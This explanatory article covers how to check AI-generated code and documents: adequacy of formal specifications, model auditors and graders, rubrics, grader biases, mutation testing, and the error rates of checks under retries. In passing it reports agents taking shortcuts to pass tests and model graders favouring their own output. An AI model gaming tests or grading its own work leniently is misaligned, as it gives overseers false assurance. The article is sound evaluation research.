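GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored almost 19 percentage points higher if the evaluator had tested its specifications only on valid inputs and correct outputs. A developer who tries a specification on only a few correct examples could be misled in the same way. The errors included postconditions that accepted a rectangle when a better one existed, and one postcondition so complicated that it rejected valid answers.

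The models often understood a problem well enough to solve it even when their specification was faulty. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 in Python out of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly and that had one correct output for each input. The open models' low scores are harder to interpret, because many of their specifications didn't compile. Each attempt was also limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes. All six models have successors, which would presumably score higher.

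Running a specification on test cases was more reliable than asking a model to judge it. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test case. The test cases also have limits, since they come from contest problems, which fit in one file and have a supply of adversarial inputs that ordinary projects lack.

### Consequences, second versions and restatements

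A developer can also try to prove something that should follow from the specification. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a proof attempt that needs no examples. If the specification determines the answer, a proof tool should be able to show that any two calls that receive the same input and satisfy the specification return equal results. When a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, the proof fails, because one call could return 1, 3, 3 and the other an empty list. Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input makes the results equal.

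A failure here is only a warning, since some tasks have several right answers. For example, a route planner may return any of several equally short routes. A specification that allows only one answer can also be wrong, as it would be if somebody required decreasing order by mistake.

Other checks target particular faults. Finding one input that satisfies the precondition shows that the precondition is not impossible to meet. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, which tries to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification, and would have found the program that returns an empty list.

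If two people or models formalise the same sentence separately, a tool can sometimes prove that the results are equivalent. If they aren't, the tool may find an input on which they differ, and whoever wrote the sentence can say which result is right. Amster and colleagues describe a system by Amrollahi and colleagues that does something similar with legal statutes. It formalises the text, translates the formula back into English, formalises that, and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. Agreement is weaker evidence that the formulas are correct if the same model wrote both.

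Someone who can't read formal logic can still judge a restatement in ordinary language. In claimcheck, a tool built by Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. One request was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification kept everything from position 0 to the second-to-last. The first model described an array without its last element, which made the mismatch obvious. If it had seen the request, it might have described the requested behavior instead of what the specification said.

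Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Its balanced accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.1%, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts. About half of this advantage disappeared when the single model also received claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common errors. As expected, claimcheck was worse at catching faulty specifications when the model that describes the specification could see the request.

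The separation may matter less as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call already scored 91.4% to 94.8%, and a variant of claimcheck did at most one point better than a single call with the list. Many of the faults were also easy to catch, such as a statement replaced by its opposite. The English description itself may be more useful to developers, who can compare it with what they wanted, including things they never wrote in the request.

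### An audit of 164 proofs

In a September 2026 study by Zhai and colleagues, agents wrote programs, specifications and proofs for all 164 HumanEval tasks. The proofs used K, a framework for defining the rules of a programming language precisely enough to run programs and reason about them. After the proofs were finished, a model audited each package and judged whether the specification matched the task and whether the proof's assumptions were justified.

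All 164 packages eventually passed, but two needed repairs after what should have been the final audit. One program splits text at whitespace. Its specification recognised only 4 of Python's 29 whitespace characters, so the proof was about a slightly different function. The other program finds a number's largest prime factor. The agents had proved that it computed a certain formula, but not that the formula gave the largest prime factor. They then added that proof in Lean.

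The 164 passes are verdicts from models. For 162 of the packages, the auditor was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had written them, in a fresh session. An expert reviewed the two repairs, which took 30 minutes. Zhai and colleagues also developed their guidance on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on new ones.

In a separate experiment, Zhai and colleagues tested whether the auditor could find faults. They prepared 12 pairs of packages, each pair with one sound version and one with a planted defect. The proofs in all 24 packages succeeded. In one defective package, an extra rule let the proof skip the program's faulty code and assume the right result. The auditor accepted all 12 sound packages and caught 10 of the 12 defects. The other two audits returned no report because the model provider was out of capacity, and both caught the defect when run again.

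With only 12 defects, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76% despite the perfect score. The defects were artificial and chosen to be easy to inspect, and the one expert who confirmed them knew which packages were supposed to be faulty. Still, the auditor did much better than GPT-5.3-Codex did when judging its own specifications. It probably helped that the auditor was a newer model and could run proofs and programs rather than only read.

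### Erdős problems in the wrong form

Mathematicians have had the same difficulty with problems posed by Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, and it found a proof within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a Lean forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

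According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection the statement came from, the Lean version had an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so removing it did no harm. The English version also had a fault. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had omitted a key condition, without which the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Aristotle had solved an easier problem than the one Erdős had in mind, and nobody had noticed the omission until then.

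Erdős Problem #728 was vaguely stated. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first AI proof settled one reading of it, but it was unclear whether Erdős intended that reading. Participants in an online forum then worked out which version they took to be the problem, and Aristotle proved that version on 6 January 2026, using an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro.

*Formal Conjectures* traces faulty formal statements to three causes: errors in translating a clear statement, original statements that leave out details, and sources that are themselves wrong. Its maintainers have fixed 291 faulty statements, at least 83% of which were translation errors. They attach small test theorems to new definitions, since a definition that makes an obvious fact false must be wrong. They also run provers on the open problems. People who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find faulty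 statements, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to recheck the formal statement.

The collection is also useful because people write and review its statements before anyone has a proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

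### Bugs outside the proved part

A program can meet an adequate specification and still have bugs, because the proof covers only part of what runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of fuzzing lean-zip, the verified compression library. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent running the fuzzers might give up early if it knew the code was verified. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two other bugs.

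The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may try to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header can trigger this. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. It used the same kind of false size without checking it, requested more memory than the computer had, and crashed.

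Verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, have had similar bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs by testing and reading the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs violated the proofs' assumptions about the surrounding software, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The researchers built a testing tool for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

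The gap is wider if the proof is about a separate model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark that asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Claude produced essentially the model printed in a well-known paper on Raft, the method that Etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. TLA+ models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same random inputs, which catches some of the differences with little effort.

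### Reviewing intent instead of code

Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues at GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, have built a prototype around the idea that people should review what the software is for and leave the code to a prover. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026), in *PDD Kit*, developed it with Microsoft Research and published it in November. PDD stands for proof-driven development, and the work goes roughly as follows:

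1. The team describes what it wants in ordinary language.
2. The kit reads the existing code, asks about cases the description leaves open, and records the answers in a document that the team can read.
3. Two reviewers approve that document.
4. The kit turns whatever it can into a formal specification, and Verus checks a proof that the agent's code satisfies it.
5. Tests cover the rest, such as the user interface or an outside encryption library.
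6. If the specification contradicts itself, the kit returns the contradiction to the team as a decision to make.

Lavaee and colleagues want to avoid what they call "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves statements that rule out almost nothing. Having people settle the intent first should help, because it gives the model less freedom to choose statements that are easy to prove. The kit also labels each result as proved or tested.

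Lavaee and colleagues report no measurements of whether this saves time or prevents bugs. The kit is meant for people with no background in formal methods, so the reviewers approve the English document and may never read the Verus conditions. A mistranslation between the two could therefore get past them, unless somebody also tests the conditions on right and wrong answers or has a model restate them.

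Reviewers also have to notice what the English leaves out. One of the kit's examples is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" (a token is a digital pass that lets its holder use the system). A program that never gave anyone a token would satisfy that sentence, just as the empty list satisfies "in order". A reviewer can fix this without reading any Rust by adding that every admin who logs in must receive a token.

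## Judging requirements that no program can compute

A reviewer can add a missing sentence about admin tokens, and a prover can then check the code against it. But if the agent that merges the customer records also has to write a clear note telling support staff what changed, somebody has to judge whether the note is clear.

Several kinds of requirement resist executable checks:

- Readability: a program can measure the length of a function, but a short function with misleading names is still hard to follow.
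- Fit with a codebase: a change can work perfectly and still add a second way of formatting dates to a project that already has one.
- Usefulness to a reader: this depends on what the reader already knows and has to do next.
- Taste: two good designers may want different things from the same page.
- Goals whose terms depend on context: a complaint about a late parcel may be urgent on 23 December and routine in January.

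Some of these requirements become checkable once someone decides exactly what they mean. For example, "fast enough" can become "under two seconds". The rest need a judge, either a person or a model.

### What maintainers think of code that passes its tests

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying a project's maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, as they would in their normal work. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. In the main analysis, a change that failed the benchmark's tests counted as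 rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

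With only 47 human changes, the true baseline could easily be 55% or 81%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. Based on the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points that METR also reports, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points with the lower baseline and 30 with the higher one, so it is large either way.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the code was poor quality (for example, it was wordy or ignored the project's standards), it broke other code, or it didn't properly fix the issue. Better tests could have caught many of the changes with the last two faults, so only part of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted comes from things no program can compute. The size of that part varied between models. Maintainers accepted only a few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus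 4's failures were due to code quality alone. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

METR also looked for false rejects. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue. But 1 in 27 is probably not a good estimate for the whole set, because METR didn't choose these changes at random and OpenAI's audit of difficult tasks in the same benchmark found far more faulty tests.

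Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models would presumably do better.

Someone has to know a project's standards before they can put them in a prompt. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. The reasons they gave included ignored guidelines, insufficient verification and fixes that didn't solve the problem, but they closed most of the pull requests without comment.

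### Breaking a standard into items

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. For the note to support staff, it might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells staff what to do if a customer's phone number is wrong after the merge | 4 |
| Explains which record survived when two shared an address | 3 |
| Avoids or explains technical terms | 2 |
| Starts with the change that affects the most customers | 1 |

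A model grader receives the request, the note and one criterion, and answers yes or no with a reason. A program then calculates the score:

score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *vᵢ* is 1 if the note meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A note that meets everything except the first criterion scores 6 out of 10. The reasons also tell the agent what to fix, which a single mark for clarity would not.

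*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics on a much larger scale. An agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch, without seeing the rubric. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The rubric writers split the main result into parts, and split those again, until an expert could judge each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such items, about 416 per paper. Each item passes or fails, and each larger part's score is the weighted average of the scores of the items or parts below it.

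The grader judges each item separately, and the files it sees depend on the item's type. To decide whether the agent has written the code for an experiment, it reads the source code. To decide whether the results match the paper, it reads the output of a fresh run on a clean machine but not the source code, so convincing code can't make up for missing results.

Starace and colleagues tested the grader by marking attempts at five papers by hand and comparing the verdicts. The model o3-mini was right on 83% of items and cost $66 per paper. The larger o1 was right on 84% but cost $830. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. These models are now old, but comparing a grader's verdicts with human ones is still a good way to test it, and here it showed that o1 was hardly worth the extra money.

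An accuracy of 83% means about 70 wrong verdicts on a typical rubric. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total score, but they can't if a single item decides whether to accept the work.

### Comparing whole pieces of work

Experts can also judge work without a list of criteria, by comparing it with other work. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) come from 44 occupations and took a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled results from models and people, taking more than an hour per comparison. They could consider structure, style and relevance even though nobody had defined those terms. Hiding the source didn't always work, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

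Two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called it a tie. Random guessing would give about 50%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and did worse on work by capable models from its own maker, OpenAI. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

A comparison shows which result is better, but both may be bad. GDPval avoids this problem by including a professional's work on the same task. A team can likewise compare a monthly report with an earlier one that its readers liked. For a new kind of document, a rubric is more practical because there is no earlier example to compare it with.

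### How often model graders agree with people

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 90% of results deserve to pass, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time without judging anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The grader that passes everything gets a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

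Two recent studies report both measures for rubrics. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) covers financial research reports. The table compares them with GDPval.

| Work judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, by rubric | 94.5% (κ = 0.82) | 87.0% to 89.5% (κ = 0.64 to 0.69) |
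| Financial reports, by rubric | 81.1% (κ = 0.62) | 84.8% (κ = 0.69) |
| Professional work, by comparison | 70.8% | 65.7% |

On the financial reports, models agreed with the analysts slightly more than the analysts agreed with one another. The models' verdicts may simply have been closer to the average opinion without being better. On the exam answers, the model's most common mistake was to pass an item that people had failed. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a newer and cheaper grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on GDPval tasks. The grader matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but the sample is too small to show an improvement.

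Model judges agree with people least on subjective requirements, where they are most needed. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On a rubric about verifiable quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high.

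The choice of grader also depends on the task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on three sets of paired answers. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred, every model's κ was between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and some models moved up or down the ranking by up to 14 places.

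Norman and colleagues stress that raw agreement on MT-Bench was much higher than κ, at 79% to 85%, and attribute the difference to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because if chance agreement is one third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would still give a κ of about 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them, so the models probably agreed with people least on answers that were about equally good.

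### Known errors and what reduces them

A grader that compares two results may prefer whichever comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs each, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three models on pairs designed to mislead the grader. In that study, asking the model to reason before giving its verdict was the best single remedy for three of the models. Scoring each result separately against a rubric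 avoids the problem because the grader sees only one result at a time.

Older graders often preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models. However, *Judging the Judges* tested padded answers and found that two Gemini models and Llama still preferred the longer version, while Claude preferred the shorter one. Padding is the better test of this bias because it changes little besides length. A team can test its own grader by padding ten good results and seeing whether their scores change.

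*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether language models favor their own work when grading. It used criteria that a program could verify, so every right answer was known. Most models still wrongly passed their own work more often than work by unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 graded about 97% of items correctly overall, but was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code. A model that misunderstood a problem while solving it may well misunderstand it again while grading. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

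Hiding the author's name does little to stop graders from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), graders ranked medical answers, and telling them which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. They favoured other models from their own family about as much as themselves, so a grader should come from a different company than the model it grades. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

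**A model grader can give different verdicts on different runs.** A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A low temperature or a majority vote over several runs makes verdicts more stable, but not necessarily right. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader that Norman and colleagues tested, but it also had the strongest position bias.

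Clearer rubrics can help as well. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work in which examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to bring model graders closer to people, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. In its own experiment, clarifying rubrics without any human verdicts made models agree more with one another, but not with people. Somebody therefore has to grade a few dozen results by hand before and after a rubric changes.

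### Combining programs, rubrics and people

Program checks, rubrics and human review work best in that order:

1. Programs check everything they can. A result that fails any of these checks goes back to the agent, whatever its other merits.
2. A model grader applies the rubric to what remains. Essential items must pass individually, and the others contribute to a score.
3. A person reviews the doubtful cases and a random sample of the accepted ones.

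The average has to exclude the essential items. Otherwise, a note that tells staff to delete the wrong record could still score well because it is well written.

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, combines the first two layers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it checks each change with held-out tests and a rubric written by the project's maintainers, which covers regressions, style and the project's conventions. Because rubric grading is subjective, Cognition also tests the rubrics with adversarial examples.

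Suppose an agent drafts 200 customer replies a week. Programs reject 30 for wrong order numbers or refund amounts. Two graders from different companies apply the rubric to the other 170. Both accept 120, both reject 20, and they disagree about 30. A person reads those 30 and a random 12 of the accepted ones. At three minutes per reply, reading these 42 takes about two hours, while reading all 200 would take ten.

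It is reasonable for people to check the items on which models disagree. In *FinResearchBench II*, the analysts also disagreed on 60% of the items on which the three models disagreed. The random 12 are still necessary because two graders can confidently make the same mistake.

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the co-founder of the software company StrongDM, describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Agents took shortcuts to pass ordinary tests, so the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often keeps these scenarios outside the codebase, and a model judges what happens when the software runs. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without straining the real services.

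StrongDM measures success by satisfaction, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. This allows for software that behaves a little differently each time, but an average can hide a complete failure. With 50 scenarios and 20 runs of each, satisfaction could be 98% even if one scenario failed every time. If that scenario is removing a former employee's access, the software isn't finished. Setting a minimum satisfaction for each scenario would catch this.

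Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach is circular, because a model judges what a model built. Hiding the scenarios from the agents doesn't answer this objection, since the builder and the judge may still misunderstand the user in the same way. As a partial safeguard, *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by a member of the team, recommends that risky work stop at a checkpoint and wait for a person. It also recommends that each change come with evidence, such as a recorded failure before the fix and a success afterwards.

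McCarthy gives no figures for how often the judge agrees with real users. The team could measure this by having a person watch a random sample of runs and say whether the user got what they wanted, which would not break its rule against reviewing code.

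## Measuring how often a check is wrong

A developer can measure how often any check is wrong, including a model grader, by running it on results already known to be right or wrong:

1. Run the check on an unmodified or empty result, which it should reject.
2. Run it on correct results that differ from the reference solution, which it should accept.
3. Run it on deliberately broken results, which it should reject.
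4. Read every case where the verdict was unexpected, and work out whether the check or the specification is at fault.
5. Estimate how often the check wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects.
6. Repair it and start again, because a repair can introduce new errors.

Suppose the check for the customer merge calls a function named `merge_customers` on the six records and compares the output with the expected one. The first three steps might go like this:

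| Result | Right verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer list, unchanged | reject | reject |
| An empty list | reject | reject |
| A correct merge in a function called `merge` | accept | **reject** |
| A merge that treats two missing addresses as a match | reject | reject |
| A merge that settles ties by keeping the last record in the list | reject | **accept** |
| A merge that handles only pairs of duplicates | reject | **accept** |

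The false reject is a fault in the specification, which never gave the function's name, so the developer should add the name to the prose. To catch the two false accepts, the developer should add two tests, one with the records in a different order and one with a third record at Cleo's address.

The first step takes seconds, but well-known benchmarks have failed it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which checks code against formal specifications, applied the same step to 1,709 program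 versions that had not yet been fixed, and the specifications rejected all of them.

Correct results that differ from the reference are harder to find. A developer can ask a second agent to do the task without seeing the reference, or can rewrite the reference so that it looks different but does the same thing. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated the rewriting, for example by renaming variables and turning one kind of loop into another, and discarded any generated test that failed on a rewritten version. A rewrite exposes tests that depend on how the code looks, but an independent solution can also expose tests that depend on the choice of method.

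### Breaking a correct program on purpose

Mutation testing systematically creates broken versions of a correct program. A tool makes one small change, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and runs the tests on the changed program, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. A surviving mutant may indicate untested behaviour.

Li and colleagues applied this to the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. They used 32 kinds of mechanical change and also asked GPT-5-mini for ten plausible but wrong versions of each fix. In 77% of the 500 tasks, at least one variant passed every test. This happened with the model's variants in 380 tasks and with the mechanical ones in only 50, so mechanical changes alone would have missed most of the gaps. In a sample they examined by hand, the most common cause was that the tests covered too few inputs. The tests for one scikit-learn task used numbers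 that gave the same result whether the program rounded them or cut off the decimals.

However, a surviving mutant may behave exactly like the original. If an earlier line of the merge has already settled ties, changing "later than" to "no earlier than" in the date comparison makes no difference. People are bad at recognising such cases. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip design, excluded mutants judged by hand to be equivalent to the original. Tests run on 72 of these killed 36, which proved that those 36 were not equivalent. The 36 survivors may not be equivalent either. Requiring tests to kill every mutant is therefore a mistake, and *SWE-Proof* points out that this requirement would reject sound specifications.

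Some of the surviving variants behind the 77% may also be harmless, although Li and colleagues tried to filter them out. They produced validated new tests for 211 tasks, or 42%, which is a firmer figure. Ten leading agents had produced roughly 3,850 patches (proposed code changes) that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 329 of them, about 8.5%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used mutants in *SWE-ABS* to look for both kinds of error. Three models voted on whether each mutant was equivalent to the reference. An equivalent mutant that failed the tests indicated a false reject, and a faulty one that passed indicated a false accept. The paper's new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches that had previously passed and cut the best agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

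Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details of the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding those 53 tasks would lower it to 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, the agent had to change how Django passes a password to a database program. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that was a number instead of text, and 25 patches failed it. The request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so the test could count as a hidden requirement.

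### Eighty times as many tests

Researchers were finding false accepts in coding benchmarks well before agents were common. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to benchmarks. The HumanEval benchmark averaged fewer than ten tests per task. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs, and a program altered them to make up to 1,000 more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A corrected reference solution supplied the right answers. The new version, HumanEval+, had about 764 tests per task.

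With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT overtook it. In one task, ChatGPT's program had to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order, but it still passed all the original tests. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions by writing their own versions and comparing the outputs. One date-checking function rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets.

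Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a small subset and measured how much each subset lowered GPT-4's score.

| Tests used | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | about 10 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to run as much of the code as the full set | 11 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to kill the same mutants | 11 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 14 | 78.7% |
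| Full set | 764 | 76.2% |

A line of code can run and still give the wrong result, so the tests chosen for coverage caught few mistakes. Tests chosen with mutants did better, but those chosen with real wrong programs caught most of the mistakes that the full set caught. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated educational plugins, mentions the related concern that artificial faults may not resemble natural ones. A team that has used agents for a while should therefore keep the agents' failed attempts and try each new check on them.

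### Estimating and reducing the errors

The two error rates have different denominators:

false accept rate = wrong results accepted / all wrong results

false reject rate = correct results rejected / all correct results

A small sample leaves a check's false accept rate very uncertain. If the check rejects all *n* wrong results in a random sample, its true false accept rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That bound is roughly 15% for 20 wrong results, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

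These estimates should come from a random sample of real attempts that somebody has judged without relying on the check. The sample has to include both accepted and rejected attempts, because a developer who investigates only rejected ones will find false rejects but never a false accept. Mutants are useful for finding gaps in the check, but they are a poor basis for these estimates because mutation tools and agents make each mistake at different rates.

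Fixing one kind of error can make the other worse. Lu and colleagues measured this on 30 of their tasks whose tests they had revised after trial runs. GPT-6 Astra judged whether each of 87 attempts per model was really correct.

| Model and tests | False accept rate | False reject rate | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, before revision | 8.1% | 68.0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after | 24.3% | 34.0% | 79% |
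| GPT-5.5, before revision | 12.5% | 80.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5, after | 30.0% | 48.9% | 67% |

The revision was clearly worthwhile for a benchmark, since the original tests had rejected most correct work. It is less clearly an improvement for someone who uses the tests to decide what to accept, because the revised tests accepted about three times as many of Terra's wrong attempts, and a smaller share of the attempts they accepted was correct.

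### Retrying until the check passes

A check that works well on single attempts can do badly in a loop. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. An agent has 1,000 tasks. Half are easy, and each attempt at one has a 50% chance of being correct. The other half are hard, and the chance is 1%. After one attempt at each task, the expected numbers are:

| Tasks | Correct attempts | Correct and accepted | Wrong attempts | Wrong and accepted |
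|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 250 | 237.5 | 250 | 25 |
| 500 hard | 5 | 4.75 | 495 | 49.5 |
| Total | 255 | 242.25 | 745 | 74.5 |

Of the 316.75 accepted results, 242.25 are correct, or about 76%.

Now suppose the agent retries each task until the check passes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the share of correct attempts that the check accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. Each attempt ends in a correct acceptance with probability *tp*, a wrong acceptance with probability *f*(1 − *p*), or a rejection and another attempt. Rejections only delay the outcome, so the chance that the final result is correct is

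*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This is 0.475 / 0.525, or about 90%, for an easy task and 0.0095 / 0.1085, or about 9%, for a hard task. Every task now ends with an accepted result, so the average is about 50%.

In the loop, the same check eventually accepts a result for every hard task, so hard tasks account for half of accepted results. After one attempt they accounted for only 17%, because the check rejected most attempts at them. On a hard task, an attempt is about ten times as likely to be wrong and accepted as to be correct and accepted, so the first result the check accepts is usually wrong.

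Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a limited number of attempts. If *s* is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, the formula multiplies the chance above by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N* for *N* attempts. For the 1,000 tasks, it gives:

| Attempts allowed | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 75 | 76% |
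| 3 | 417 | 175 | 70% |
| 5 | 461 | 246 | 65% |
| 10 | 482 | 359 | 57% |
| No limit | 496 | 504 | 50% |

Removing a limit of five attempts adds 35 correct results and 258 wrong ones. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct result does good, the best limit is three attempts. If the harm is more than about 3.25 times the good, even one attempt is worse than none, unless somebody reviews the accepted results.

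*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a similar pattern with real programs. It used HumanEval's original tests as the check and the HumanEval+ tests to determine which programs were correct. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. Weaker models also produced more false accepts, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. These models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model working on tasks it can rarely do.

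Lowering the false accept rate helps a loop much more than lowering the false reject rate. If the check accepted only 1% of wrong attempts instead of 10%, about 74% of the results in the unlimited loop would be correct. If it accepted every correct attempt but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the figure would stay at about 50%.

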